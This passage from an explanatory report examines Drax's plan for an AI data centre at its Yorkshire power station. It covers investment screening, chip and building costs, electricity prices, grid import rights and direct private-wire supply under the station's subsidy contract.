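The energy rules cover companies that generate, transmit or supply electricity. A data centre mostly uses electricity, and a contract to buy power from Drax would not give the joint venture a stake in Drax. If the joint venture wanted to buy more than 25% of the company that owns the power station, it would almost certainly have to notify the government.

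The original definition of data infrastructure mainly covered companies that handle data for public authorities. In 2025 the government proposed widening it to include more commercial data centres. With a wider definition, it would matter less whether Radiant's customers at Drax are public bodies.

The larger difficulty is that there is no data centre at Drax to buy. If the joint venture leased land and built on it, it would be acquiring an asset, and the duty to notify covers only acquisitions of companies. Ministers can still call in the purchase or lease of an asset, and they might do so here because the land is beside Britain's largest power station. Developers in this position often notify voluntarily, since ministers can otherwise step in for up to five years after a deal, and few lenders would want that risk on a £2.5bn building.

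Ministers judge a deal by what is being acquired, who the buyer is and how much control it would gain. Under the government's published policy, a sovereign wealth fund is not automatically a greater risk than any other buyer. Qatar is a friendly state with large investments in Britain to protect. Based on what is public about the deal, ministers seem more likely to impose conditions on site access or data security than to block it.

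The government publishes its final orders, which impose conditions or block a deal, but it does not normally announce that it has received a notification or cleared a deal. A lack of news therefore doesn't show whether the companies have notified the government.

### Would the site give Britain "sovereign" AI?

Drax says several times on its project page that the data centre would strengthen Britain's "sovereign AI capability", but doesn't define the phrase. People in the industry use "sovereign" in more than one way, and whether Drax is right depends largely on which meaning is intended.

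Radiant uses "sovereign" for cloud services that keep data within a country's borders, according to Private Equity Wire. A data centre in Yorkshire could do this whoever owned it. The building would be subject to British courts and regulators, and the owners could not move it if they had a dispute with the government. Brookfield uses the word similarly for its projects in France and South Korea, where it is also a foreign investor.

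There is also a practical case for the description. The government wants to expand national computing capacity 20-fold by 2030, and Reuters puts the public money for this at up to £2bn, less than the estimated cost of Phase 1 alone. If Britain accepted only computing capacity it had paid for itself, it would have much less, and British companies and public bodies would send more of their work to data centres abroad. Foreign investors already own much of Britain's infrastructure, and the state controls it mainly through regulation.

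In a stricter sense, sovereign capability is computing that a country can rely on even against the wishes of foreign companies or governments. The Drax plan does much less to provide this. The chips would probably come from Nvidia, and their export is subject to American controls. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies within their jurisdiction, even data stored overseas. It would apply to an American tenant and might apply to Radiant, depending on how much control Brookfield's New York business has over Radiant.

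Qatar and Brookfield are unlikely to shut the data centre down suddenly, because they would lose a lot of money by switching it off while it had paying customers. They would have more influence through routine decisions, such as which customers to accept, what to charge and whether to replace the chips after five years. Britain would have no special say in these decisions unless it negotiated one.

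The government could do so by becoming a customer, or by asking for part of the capacity to go to British universities, companies or public services in return for its help with planning and power. Drax's published conditions for Phase 1 require an "acceptable tenant", but they do not require any capacity to go to British users. An American cloud company that took all 100 MW for customers around the world could meet them.

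## What would £2.5bn, and later £20bn, pay for?

Most of the money would buy computers. At typical costs, about £1.7bn of the £2.5bn for Phase 1 would go on chips, memory, networking and other hardware, and about £0.8bn on the building and its electrical and cooling equipment. The building could last for decades, but the computers would be out of date in about five years.

### Does the £2.5bn include chips?

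Brookfield explicitly includes chips in its total of more than £20bn, but its wording for the £2.5bn Phase 1 is less direct. Sean divides £2.5bn by 100 MW to get £25m per megawatt, and infers that this covers chips because the total does. The inference is reasonable, since the £2.5bn is part of the total.

Building costs also make it hard to see how Brookfield could spend £2.5bn on Phase 1 without buying chips. That sum is £25m per megawatt, or $33.5m at $1.34 to the pound. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives $10m to $20m per megawatt for an "AI-optimized" data centre, and the brokerage firm Bernstein allows about $15m for the land, building and plant alone. At Bernstein's figure, a 100 MW data centre without chips would cost about £1.1bn.

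### The cost per megawatt

The whole project works out at £20m per megawatt, if it costs exactly £20bn and reaches exactly 1 GW. Brookfield and Drax say "more than" for both figures, so this is only a rough guide. Here are both rates beside other estimates, converted to dollars per gigawatt:

| Estimate | Cost per GW |
|---|---|
| Drax, at the Phase 1 rate | $33.5bn |
| Drax, whole project | $26.8bn |
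| Bernstein, 2025 | $35bn |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50bn to $60bn |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | $47.3bn |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | $34.6bn to $39.5bn |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Over $30bn |
| Epoch AI, per GW of server power | $44bn |

The 2025 figures come from Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's June estimate assumes Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, breaks down the estimate into its components. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026) attributes almost the same figure to the manufacturer Foxconn. It also gives the same yearly power bill as Bernstein, so the Foxconn figure may not be a separate estimate.

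Bernstein lowered its figure in October mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage, according to 观点网's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Its estimate varies with the type of chip and is highest for Vera Rubin. IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is for a site in Abilene, Texas.

Phase 1 is slightly cheaper than Bernstein's October range, which would put 100 MW at £2.6bn to £2.9bn. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a much higher estimate of $44bn per gigawatt, but it counts only the power that reaches the servers. Bernstein assumes that racks of computers use about 78% of a site's electricity, with cooling and electrical losses taking most of the rest. Applying that share to Epoch AI's estimate gives about $34bn per gigawatt of total power, which is almost exactly the Phase 1 rate. This is weak evidence that Drax's 100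 MW is the power for the whole site rather than the computers alone, since Brookfield might instead be planning to buy cheaper chips.

The £20bn is harder to reconcile with current prices. At Bernstein's October rates, 1 GW would cost £26bn to £29bn. Brookfield may expect prices to fall by the 2030s, or some later tenants to bring their own chips. The simplest explanation is that "more than £20bn" is a minimum and the real figure would be several billion higher.

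Brookfield's Paducah project is even more expensive, at about $56bn per gigawatt of data centre, based on the U.S. Department of Energy's investment figure. The new gas plants and batteries there probably explain only a small part of the difference.

### Chips, networking and buildings

The main chips in an AI data centre are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for AI models. A Vera Rubin rack is a cabinet holding 72 of them. In June, Bernstein estimated that each GPU costs about $55,000 and a full rack about $9.1m. The table uses that estimate, as 卜 sets it out, and divides the £2.5bn in the same proportions.

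| Part | Cost per GW | Same share of £2.5bn |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $14.1bn | £750m |
| Memory and storage | $11.4bn | £600m |
| Networking | $4.5bn | £240m |
| Other rack parts, including ordinary processors, cooling and power supplies | $2.3bn | £120m |
| Land, building, electrical and cooling plant | $15.0bn | £790m |

Memory and storage would probably take a smaller share now, since Bernstein has cut its estimate for the rack to $7.52m. Liquid cooling, which racks this dense need, accounts for a fairly modest 7% to 10% of construction costs in Epoch AI's estimate.

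Equipment left over from the coal units might save some money on the last row, but the developer would still have to build the halls, distribute power inside them and install backup supplies.

### How many chips could 100 MW run?

If 100 MW is the limit for the whole site, about 78 MW would reach the racks. Each Vera Rubin rack is rated at 220 kW, so the site could run about 355 racks, or roughly 25,500 GPUs. If the 100 MW covers only the computers, the site could run about 32,700 GPUs.

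The budget might allow fewer racks than the power supply would. At $7.52m each, 355 racks would cost $2.7bn, leaving less than $0.7bn of the $3.35bn for everything else. Bernstein's June figure implies that land, building and plant would cost $1.5bn. If Brookfield had to spend that full amount, it could afford about 250 racks, or about 18,000 GPUs. A range of 18,000 to 25,500 GPUs is therefore reasonable for a site full of today's best chips, though by 2028 Nvidia will probably be selling a newer chip with a different price and power demand.

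Phase 1 would be a substantial data centre, but small compared with the largest ones. The largest operating site in Epoch AI's September 2026 list, "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI business. It has 946 MW of power for its computers, about twelve times the 78 MW that Phase 1 would have for its own. Even a 1 GW site at Drax, with about 780 MW for its computers, would be smaller than Colossus 2 already is.

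In May, Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of 1 GW or more were due to come online that year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two more doublings would quadruple the record by early 2028, when Phase 1 is supposed to open. Phase 1 therefore seems better suited to running finished models for customers, or training smaller ones, than to training the world's largest models.

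### Who would own what, and how they would be paid

The companies have not published these terms, but given their roles, Drax would probably keep the land and lease it to the project. In Phase 1 it would earn rent and perhaps a fee for managing the power supply. It could earn far more from selling electricity in the later phases.

Brookfield and Qai's joint venture would presumably own the building, since it is supplying the capital. Customers could install their own computers and pay rent, usually by the megawatt, or buy computing from Radiant on chips owned by Radiant or the joint venture.

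A contract can combine computing services with a lease on the data centre. Microsoft's agreement with the data centre company Nscale for a site in West Virginia has an initial term of several years for the services and a long-term lease on the building, according to a company announcement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. This suits chips and buildings, which have very different lifetimes, because the customer pays for the chips while they are useful and continues paying for the building afterwards.

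Spreading the cost of £1.7bn of equipment over five years comes to about £340m a year, and spreading the other £790m over twenty years adds £40m. If 18,000 to 25,500 GPUs were in use every hour of the year, the owner would need to charge roughly £1.70 to £2.40 per GPU per hour to recover these costs. The price would have to be higher to cover electricity, interest, staff, profit and any hours when the chips stood idle.

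### Why the customer has to come first

At this rate the computer equipment in Phase 1 would lose about £340m of its value a year, or nearly £1m a day, whether or not it had a customer. A warehouse left empty for a year also costs its owner money, but it keeps roughly the same value.

Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Bernstein estimated that the computing hardware in a rack of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's previous generation, cost $3.4m in 2025. A Vera Rubin rack costs a little more than twice as much by the October estimate, but it can reportedly do 3.5 times as many calculations per second. A given amount of computing therefore costs over a third less to buy, and anyone renting out the older chips has to compete with that lower cost. A chip shortage can keep old chips valuable for longer, but a lender would be unwise to count on one.

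A bank can sell an office block if its owner cannot repay a loan, but chips are weaker security. If Radiant failed to find a customer for two years, the bank would be left with two-year-old chips and might have to sell them when other owners were selling too. A signed contract is better security than the chips. If a financially strong customer must pay for five years, the lender can set repayments so that the debt falls at least as fast as the equipment loses value.

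Brookfield and Qai could avoid the problem by paying for everything themselves, but they would then be taking the same risk with their own investors' money, and Brookfield has told its investors that it does not build speculatively. A tenant that brought its own chips would relieve them of most of that risk and cut the cost of Phase 1 to perhaps £0.8bn.

### The electricity bill

A constant load of 100 MW would use 0.88 TWh a year. Actual use would be somewhat lower, since computers rarely all run at full power at the same time.

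The lowest plausible electricity bill is the wholesale cost alone. As of September 2026, Drax had contracted to sell a small amount of its 2028 output at an average of £70.50/MWh. Its contracted sales for 2026 to 2028 as a whole averaged about £85/MWh. At those prices the electricity would cost £62m to £74m a year, before network charges, taxes and the levies that pay for energy subsidies.

British industry pays much more than the wholesale price. The table below compares prices across countries using approximate averages for industrial users from British government statistics for 2023, so present prices will differ.

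| Country | Price per MWh | Yearly bill for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £260 | About £230m |
| France and Germany | About £180 | About £160m |
| United States | About £65 | About £57m |

A site drawing 100 MW straight from the transmission network should pay less for electricity than the British average, which includes many small firms. Its bill would probably fall well inside the range of £62m to £230m, and £150m is a fair middle guess.

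Bernstein argues that capital, not electricity, is the main expense of an AI data centre. For a one-gigawatt site, it estimates $1.3bn a year for electricity, at a price equivalent to about £112/MWh, and $7.9bn a year for depreciation of the site and its equipment. The argument is weaker in Britain, where electricity at the average industrial price would cost about $3bn a year, nearly 40% of the depreciation.

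Chips cost much the same everywhere, so electricity is one of the few large costs that depend on location. At 2023 average prices, running Phase 1 in Yorkshire would cost about £170m a year more than running it in the United States. A customer would need a reason to pay the difference, such as a rule that its data must stay in Britain or a lack of sites elsewhere with power available soon. Taking power directly from Drax's generators might avoid some of the network charges and levies, but only for the later phases.

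### How much of the money would stay in Britain?

Drax calls the plan "a potential £20bn investment in Yorkshire" on its project page. The equipment would be in Yorkshire, but most of the money would go to the companies that make it. Nvidia is American, its most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. British firms might earn something from delivering and installing the racks, but probably only a small part of the £1.7bn.

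The other £790m offers British companies more. Groundworks, construction and electrical installation need people on site, while the developer could import transformers, generators and chillers. If half of this money stayed in the country, that would be about £400m, or 16% of the cost of Phase 1. The half is an assumption, because neither Drax nor Brookfield has published a figure. Drax says it aims to "maximise local investment and jobs", but doesn't set a target.

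Once the site opened, its largest regular payment in Britain would probably be for electricity, with wages much smaller. According to 卜, Bernstein thinks even the largest data centres need only eight to ten employees, which seems too low for a site that runs day and night. The Department of Energy expects about 600 permanent jobs and 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah, Kentucky. Scaling those figures to the size of Phase 1 gives about 33 permanent jobs and 440 in construction, or fewer if many of the Kentucky jobs are at the new power plants.

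After about five years the owner or the tenant would have to buy new computers to keep the site competitive. The second set could cost as much as the first, and nearly all of that money would go abroad too.

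## Does the existing grid connection let the data centre avoid the queue?

The existing connection could save Phase 1 several years, because the site is next to a large substation and has transformers that once served the coal units. But a power station's right to export electricity does not give a data centre the right to import 100 MW. In November 2026 Phase 1 still needed network approval, and Drax had not published a confirmed figure for how much power the site may import.

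### How a large user joins the grid

A developer that wants 100 MW usually applies to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs Britain's electricity system and manages the queue of projects waiting for a connection. The application gives the site, the amount of power and the date the developer wants it. NESO then works with the owner of the local transmission network, which in England and Wales is National Grid, to model whether the extra demand would overload any line or transformer, including when a fault or maintenance has put another one out of service.

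NESO replies with an offer that lists the necessary works, their estimated cost and a connection date. A developer that signs must provide financial security, so that other customers do not bear the whole cost if the project fails after National Grid has started building. The energy regulator, Ofgem, approves the rules for this process and limits how much network companies can recover through electricity bills.

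Some of the works are local, such as a new cable and transformer. The longest delays usually come from reinforcement, which means strengthening other parts of the network to carry the extra power. Nick Winser, then the government's Electricity Networks Commissioner, found in 2023 that a major new transmission line took 12 to 14 years to plan and build. A project near spare capacity may connect in two or three years, but one that depends on a new line can easily get a connection date in the mid-2030s.

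Long waits for grid connections have changed how developers choose sites. BCLP advises them to have a power strategy before they buy land or sign an anchor tenant. Invezz's *Drax to convert Yorkshire power station into 1GW data centre* (2025) reports that companies increasingly look for sites that are already connected. Gardiner told Reuters in December 2025 that Drax would "effectively provide the land and the power connection and the power". Two months later he spoke of selling "powered land", the industry's term for a site that comes with an electricity supply.

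### The queue and its reform

For years the queue mainly affected wind farms, solar farms and batteries. Electricity demand in Britain fell from the mid-2000s until the early 2020s, so few large users needed new capacity. But the queue of projects that would use power grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to figures Ofgem published in February 2026.

Ofgem said in February that about 140 data centre projects made up about 50 GW of the queue, and Drax uses the same figure in an opinion article. 50 GW is around two-fifths of the June 2025 total and slightly more than the whole country uses at its winter peak. The projects average more than 350 MW each, so Phase 1 at Drax is small by comparison.

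Developers will never build much of the capacity in the queue. Applying has been cheap compared with the value of a connection, so a developer with one customer may apply at several sites and build at whichever gets the earliest connection date. There is no reliable count of these speculative applications. As a rough comparison, the queue is about eight times the 6 GW of data centres that, according to Drax, the government aims to have by 2030. Some of the remaining projects are serious plans for the 2030s, but most probably are not.

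Until 2025 NESO dealt with projects roughly in the order they applied, so one without land or money could hold up others that were ready to build. Ofgem approved new rules in April 2025, and NESO announced the reordered queue in December. To get a firm connection date, a project must now show that it is ready, for example by having rights to its land. Generators and batteries must also fit the government's clean power plan, which limits how much of each technology can go ahead. Users of power face no such limit, and the reform did much less to shorten their part of the queue.

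Ofgem therefore asked for views in February 2026 on further changes for large users, including bigger financial commitments and stricter checks on progress. The government has separately proposed letting projects it considers strategic connect sooner. The Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, makes it easier for ministers and Ofgem to change the connection rules but does not itself move any data centre forward in the queue. In its new Data Centre Covenant, the government also promises faster connections for strategic projects. Gardiner welcomed the covenant, saying the priority "must be turning that ambition into delivery".

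Drax joined North Yorkshire's council and the University of York in a bid for an AI Growth Zone, an area where the government helps data centres get power and planning permission. The government rejected the bid, which was for a 1.2 GW site, according to ServerNews' *Великобритания отклонило заявку на создание 1,2-ГВт «углеродно-отрицательного» ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Without Growth Zone status, the project depends more heavily on its existing grid connection.

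### Export rights and import rights

Transmission entry capacity is the right to send electricity to the grid. A station with 1,000 MW of capacity may put up to 1,000 MW onto the transmission network, and pays yearly charges based on that figure. The right to draw electricity from the grid is separate, and the station's connection agreement sets the most it may take.

Power stations need to import electricity because they use it themselves. A coal unit needs power for its pumps, fans and the mills that grind the coal before it can start. This equipment typically uses 5% to 8% of the unit's output, so a 650 MW unit might need 30 to 50 MW.

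The lines and substation that carry power out of Drax can also bring it in. Power flows along a line towards areas that use more than they generate, and a transformer that raises the voltage of outgoing power can also lower the voltage of incoming power. Drax should therefore not need a second set of pylons.

Network planners still have to study imports separately from exports. An export study checks whether the lines leading away from the station can carry its power when output is high. Imports are hardest to supply when the station is producing nothing, which will happen more often from April 2027, when the new contract will subsidise much less output. With the station generating 2.6 GW, a data centre next door that used 100 MW would only reduce the amount flowing out. On a windy summer night with all four units off, the grid would have to supply the whole 100 MW.

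The Drax site is probably a good place to add a load of this size. Drax describes the neighbouring substation as one of the largest in the country. The six coal units sent out nearly 4 GW when they were all running, and Phase 1 would take about 2.5% of that, so it would be surprising if the main lines could not carry it. The harder questions are likely to be about smaller equipment, such as what condition the old transformers are in and whether the data centre would have another supply if one of them failed.

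Someone also has to hold the right to import electricity from the grid. Drax could ask NESO to change the power station's existing agreement, or the data centre could apply as a new customer at the same substation. Drax seems to prefer the first option, since its November statement to the stock exchange describes imports through "existing infrastructure" that Drax would manage. Either way, NESO would have to assess the new load. If it found that the network needed major works, Phase 1 could have to wait for them like any other project.

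### What Drax has confirmed about imports

Gardiner sounded confident about the first 100 MW on a call with analysts in February 2026. He said that Drax's ability to quickly use "100 MW of in-feed", meaning power coming into the site, set it apart, and that not many people had that much available (MarketBeat, *Drax Group H2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A listener could reasonably have concluded that Drax already had permission to use that power.

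Drax was more cautious in its November press release, which made Phase 1 subject to regulatory and network approvals from "Government and the system operator", meaning NESO. This condition suggests that Drax does not yet have all the rights it needs. It may have some import rights left over from the coal units and need approval to increase them or use them for a different purpose. Drax has not publicly described any talks with NESO or National Grid, so outsiders cannot tell how far the request has got.

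The old equipment might explain why the first phase is 100 MW. Two coal units of about 650 MW each would have needed roughly 65 to 100 MW for their pumps, fans and mills. Drax may think 100 MW is the most the old transformers can carry. This is a guess, because Drax has not published the transformers' ratings.

Drax's figures may also be inconsistent. The stock-exchange statement gives Phase 1 "up to 100MW of compute capacity", which suggests that the 100 MW covers only the computers. If so, the data centre would need about 128 MW from the grid, based on Bernstein's assumption about cooling and electrical losses.

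Drax may be using "compute capacity" loosely, or the transformers may be able to carry more than 100 MW. The approval from NESO should settle this, because it must cover all the power the site draws, including for cooling. For now, a tenant would want to see the import agreement before relying on the full 100 MW.

### The unused 1.4 GW

Drax's grid access exceeds its working generation by about 1.4 GW, which is mostly capacity that the last two coal units used. In its July 2025 results, republished by Stockopedia, Drax put the figure at 1.3 GW and called it "current non-biomass capacity". Rounding probably explains the difference. Three small, old gas turbines at the station may still use a little of this capacity.

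Drax does not define "grid access", but the figure matches the output of the six original coal units, so the term most likely refers to the right to export power. Even if Drax holds all of the old export capacity, it may be able to import only a small fraction of that amount.

A connected power station can generally keep export rights it is not using, as long as it keeps paying the yearly charges. The recent reforms mainly affect projects that have not yet connected. The charge varies by region and year, but at, say, £5 per kilowatt, Drax would pay £7m a year to keep 1.4 GW. That would be a modest price for the chance to build something later. Ofgem could in principle change the rules to make owners give up unused capacity, though companies that had paid to keep it would object.

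Spare export rights are useful for new generators and batteries. Drax's *Half Year Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) includes plans to "fully utilise" the 4 GW, with a data centre and additional generation as options. A battery would also need import rights to charge, so a large one at the station might compete with the data centre for import capacity.

### Would Drax be jumping the queue?

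Reusing the connection would be fair if it took nothing from anyone else. The old transformers stand on Drax's own site, and a developer elsewhere in Yorkshire could not easily use them. New high-voltage transformers can take two to four years to arrive, so it would be wasteful to leave working ones idle while a data centre elsewhere waited for new ones. Richard Gwilliam, who is responsible for planning the station's future, argues in an article for Drax that reuse is the "fastest and most credible" way to supply large new users, in contrast to "waiting a decade for network reinforcement". The basic point is sound, although Drax has an obvious interest in making it and a decade is towards the long end of the range.

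When bottlenecks stop the network from carrying all the available power, NESO pays some generators, often wind farms, to produce less and others to produce more. Drax says these costs reached £1.7bn in 2024/25, up 64% on the year before. A data centre near the wind farms could use some of the power that would otherwise be wasted. However, much of that waste is in Scotland and the power station is well south of the border, so Phase 1 would help only with wind power that had already got past the Scottish bottlenecks.

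The objection is that the network beyond the site is shared. Suppose it could supply another 300 MW in the area before it needed reinforcement, and three developers had each asked for 100 MW several years ago. If NESO let Drax import 100 MW, one of the three would have to wait for the reinforcement. Drax would have overtaken that developer because it owned an old coal station. Electricity customers, who have paid for the transmission network through their bills for decades, might also ask why Drax should get the benefit.

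NESO has not published an assessment of the request, so we cannot yet tell whether anyone would lose out in this way. The risk looks small for Phase 1, which is equivalent to about 0.2% of the data centre capacity in the queue. If NESO finds that the load fits without delaying earlier applicants, there is little reason to object. If it would delay them, Drax's equipment would still be a good reason to build there eventually, but would not do much to justify letting the company connect before them.

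### How much time would it save?

A developer starting from scratch in November 2026 would get power in late 2031 after a five-year wait, or in late 2036 after the decade-long wait that Gwilliam mentions. Drax is aiming for early 2028, so the existing connection would save roughly four to nine years if NESO approves the import without major works. It would save only about a year compared with a new site near spare capacity, but there are few such sites.

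Speed is the main advantage the site can offer a Phase 1 customer. On the February call, Barclays analyst Dominic Nash suggested that a data centre buying power through the grid had no real competitive advantage at Drax except speed. Gardiner replied mainly by describing the advantages of the later phases.

The project has already lost some of this lead. Its target opening date has slipped from 2027 to early 2028, even though the substation and transformers were already in place. Another year's delay would matter little against a rival that had to wait until 2036, but it could lose the project a customer that had found another site with power.

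Drax's other plants show that the network can cause problems even after a developer has a connection date. Its new gas-fired power stations are behind schedule, mainly because of delays to their grid connections, according to DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Drax expects strong 2025 results as FlexGen and data centre plans advance*. At Cruachan, its pumped-storage hydro station in Scotland, equipment belonging to the local network company failed in December 2025 and cut off two of the four units. Drax expects the outage to continue into 2027.

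A data centre could not tolerate an outage like that, because backup generators can cover hours or days without the grid, but not a year. Phase 1 would need at least two separate supplies from the substation, each able to carry the full load while the other was out of service. If the old coal transformers cannot provide this, Drax will have to buy new ones. Delivery takes two to four years, so the early 2028 date would be very difficult to meet unless Drax has already ordered them.

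The connection is less helpful for the later phases. Drax's half-year results and its November stock-exchange statement both describe Phase 2 as an additional 500 MW. The power station is meant to supply this directly, but its units will sometimes break down or need maintenance. If the customer wanted full backup from the grid, Drax would need import rights for another 500 MW, five times as much as for Phase 1. The old coal transformers are unlikely to be large enough for that, and a request of this size could delay other projects in Yorkshire. Drax might then have to join the queue.

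## How would the power station supply the later phases directly?

Drax would run cables from its own generators to the data centre and sell the electricity under a long-term contract, without sending it through the public grid. Until March 2031 it needs permission to do this, and the most it can ask for is 500 MW. Over a year the station could easily produce enough extra electricity for a data centre of that size, but on the coldest evenings that 500 MW would no longer be available to everyone else. Without subsidy, the power might cost about £140/MWh, while Drax has been selling its future output for £70 to £85/MWh.

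### The cable and the contract

Each of Drax's four generating units produces electricity at a little over 20,000 volts. A transformer raises this to 400,000 volts, and the power passes through a meter into the substation next door. To supply the data centre directly, Drax would add a second route on its own side of that meter, through switches and transformers. The meter would then record only the power left over for the grid. This arrangement is called "behind the meter" supply, and the cable to the data centre is called a private wire.

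The cables would be short, since the power station and the data centre are on the same estate. Links of this size commonly run at 132,000 volts. At that voltage, 500 MW is about 2,200 amps, so Drax would probably need several cables side by side. They would cost very little compared with the data centre.

The generators would almost certainly stay connected to the grid as well. One unit produces up to 645 MW, so a unit serving a 500 MW data centre would have up to 145 MW left to sell. The data centre's demand would also change from second to second as its chips started and finished work, and a wood-fired boiler cannot adjust that fast. Other generators on the grid would absorb the difference.

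The plan for Phases 2 and 3 is a PPA with a physical link, although a PPA does not require a private wire. Many companies have PPAs with wind farms hundreds of miles away and receive the power through the public grid. Quartr's *Drax Group (DRX) Trading Update summary* (2025) lists long-term PPAs for "distributed" renewable power among the options Drax was assessing, so Drax may also have had its other plants in mind.

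The contract would have to set the price and how it changes with inflation and the cost of pellets. It would also have to set how much the customer must pay for power it doesn't use, and what Drax owes if the generators stop. Stan reports that Gardiner told Bloomberg Phases 2 and 3 would secure the station's future for "another 50 years". The generators date from the 1970s and 1980s, so the oldest would be more than a century old by then. A power purchase agreement (PPA) of 10 to 20 years is more plausible.

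### Licences for a private wire

Under the Electricity Act 1989, a company in Great Britain needs a separate licence or exemption to generate electricity, distribute it or supply it to customers. Drax already has a licence to generate.

Distribution should be the easier of the other two. Anyone who distributes electricity only to businesses is exempt, with no limit on the amount. In England, lines of up to 132,000 volts count as distribution. Higher-voltage lines count as transmission, which has much stricter rules, so Drax has a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the voltage down.

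Supply is more complicated because only some on-site sales are exempt, depending on who generates the power, who buys it and where they are. If the sale to the data centre did not qualify, Drax could use its own licensed supply business or ask the government for an individual exemption. The customer would also have some protection, because the operator of a private network must generally let its customers buy from another supplier.

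None of this looks likely to stop the project. Private wires are common at factories and ports, and BCLP says developers are ready to assess alternatives because they cannot be sure when they will get a grid connection. A private wire at Drax would be unusual for its scale and because the generators already supply the public.

### Which charges would the data centre avoid?

A business that buys electricity through the grid pays substantial network charges and levies on top of the price of the electricity. Network charges cover the pylons, the cables and the cost of balancing the system. Levies pay for the Renewables Obligation, CfDs and the capacity market, through which the government pays power stations to be available in winter. Licensed suppliers pay the levies according to how much electricity they sell, and pass the cost on to their customers.

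The levies generally do not apply to power that an exempt company supplies without using the public grid. The Renewables Obligation alone added about £33/MWh in 2025/26. At that rate, a 500 MW data centre running all year would avoid about £145m.

Other customers would have to pay the difference, because the cost of supporting existing wind farms does not fall when one customer leaves the system. Spread over all other electricity sold in Britain, £145m would add around 60p/MWh, or less than £2 a year for a typical household. The data centre would also avoid the levy that pays for CfDs, so it would contribute nothing to Drax's own subsidy.

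If the customer would otherwise have built a data centre elsewhere in Britain and bought power through the grid, other consumers lose its contribution to these costs. If it would have built in Norway or Texas, they neither lose nor gain. Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade association, argues that data centres connected to the grid could benefit other consumers by spreading the costs over more electricity. A data centre supplied by private wire would do little to spread them.

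The network charges are harder to avoid. Since 2023 large sites have paid much of their share of the transmission network's cost as a fixed charge. Ofgem made this change partly because companies with their own generators were avoiding the cost. If the data centre kept a grid connection for emergencies, it would still pay some network charges.

The savings would also shrink over time. The Renewables Obligation stops supporting its oldest power stations in 2027 and the last ones in 2037, so the levy will fall while Drax hopes to be selling direct power. If several large data centres moved behind the meter, a future government could also extend the levies to private wires. A careful customer would want the PPA to specify who would pay them.

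### The 500 MW clause

Drax's subsidy contract requires it to ask permission before it supplies a data centre from its biomass units between 2027 and 2031. Michael Shanks, a minister in the energy department, explained this in a written answer to Parliament in January 2026 (Shanks, 2026, *Drax Power*).

The department and the LCCC would judge a request on security of supply, value for money and sustainability. None of these has a published threshold, so ministers would have wide discretion. Shanks wrote "should such a request arise", which suggests that Drax had not made one by then.

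The clause may have been a late addition. Pocklington (2025), then the department's most senior civil servant, sent MPs a summary of the provisional terms in March 2025 that does not mention a data centre. In November 2025 Drax announced that the signed contract had no significant changes from those terms. Either the two sides added the clause after March and Drax thought it minor, or it was already in the terms and the department thought it too minor to include in the summary.

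The detailed terms of the contract determine whether the 500 MW would leave the subsidy. The LCCC released them on 1 December 2025 and lists them in its *Guidance and Publications*. The minister's letter about the contract to a House of Lords committee, sent on 5 February (DESNZ, 2026), is also public. Neither Shanks's January answer nor Drax's announcements resolve the question. There are three obvious ways to treat the power, with very different effects on bills. The table assumes a market reference price of £80/MWh, at which the whole contract would cost consumers about £490m a year.

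| Treatment of the 500 MW | Yearly subsidy |
|---|---|
| It leaves the contract, and the limit on subsidised output falls in proportion | About £395m |
| Direct sales earn no subsidy, but the limit stays the same | About £490m |
| Direct sales earn subsidy and count towards the limit | About £490m, with up to £330m supporting the data centre's power |

The last option seems unlikely to pass a test of consumer value, since households would be paying for a technology company's electricity. Drax does not seem to want it either. Gardiner, in *New deal with the Government provides the foundations for Drax Power Station*, wrote that Drax could supply a data centre once it had met its obligations to the government, and that data centre users would pay. He presented this as a way to move the station off support from bill payers. The 500 MW would therefore probably earn no subsidy.

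That still leaves a large difference between the first two rows. If the limit stayed the same, consumers would pay the full £490m for a station with a fifth less capacity available to them. The LCCC could reasonably ask for a lower limit or a payment in return. Replacing the capacity would not be very expensive. The government's main auction for capacity in 2028/29 closed at £60 per kilowatt. At that price, 500 MW would cost £30m a year, or about £7 for each megawatt-hour sold to the data centre.

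Consumers might also get money back through a profit share. Slaughter and May (2025), the law firm that advised Drax, confirms that the signed contract includes one. Under the provisional terms, the LCCC would take 30% of the station's yearly profit above £160m and 60% above £210m. If direct sales counted towards the profit share and raised the yearly profit from £160m to £260m, consumers would receive £45m. If those sales did not count, Drax would keep the whole £100m increase.

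The clause expires with the contract in March 2031. Drax would not need this permission after that, and Phase 3 should never need it. But if the target for Phase 2 is 2028, nobody would finance it on the assumption that it could start in 2031, so the request has to come before the financing.

### Does the station have 500 MW to spare?

The contract supports 6 TWh a year, which is 26% of the 22.8 TWh the generators could produce at full power. Nexithon Technologies puts the share at roughly 30%, which is a little high. A data centre using 500 MW constantly would need 4.4 TWh a year.

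The contract also sets limits for each half of the year. In Pocklington's summary, the station must run at an average of at least 33% of its capacity in winter and 11% in summer, and it earns subsidy only up to 38% and 16%. With four units of 645 MW, those percentages come to:

| TWh | October to March | April to September | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the station could produce | 11.3 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
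| Least it must produce | 3.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Most that can earn subsidy | 4.3 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Needed by a 500 MW data centre | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

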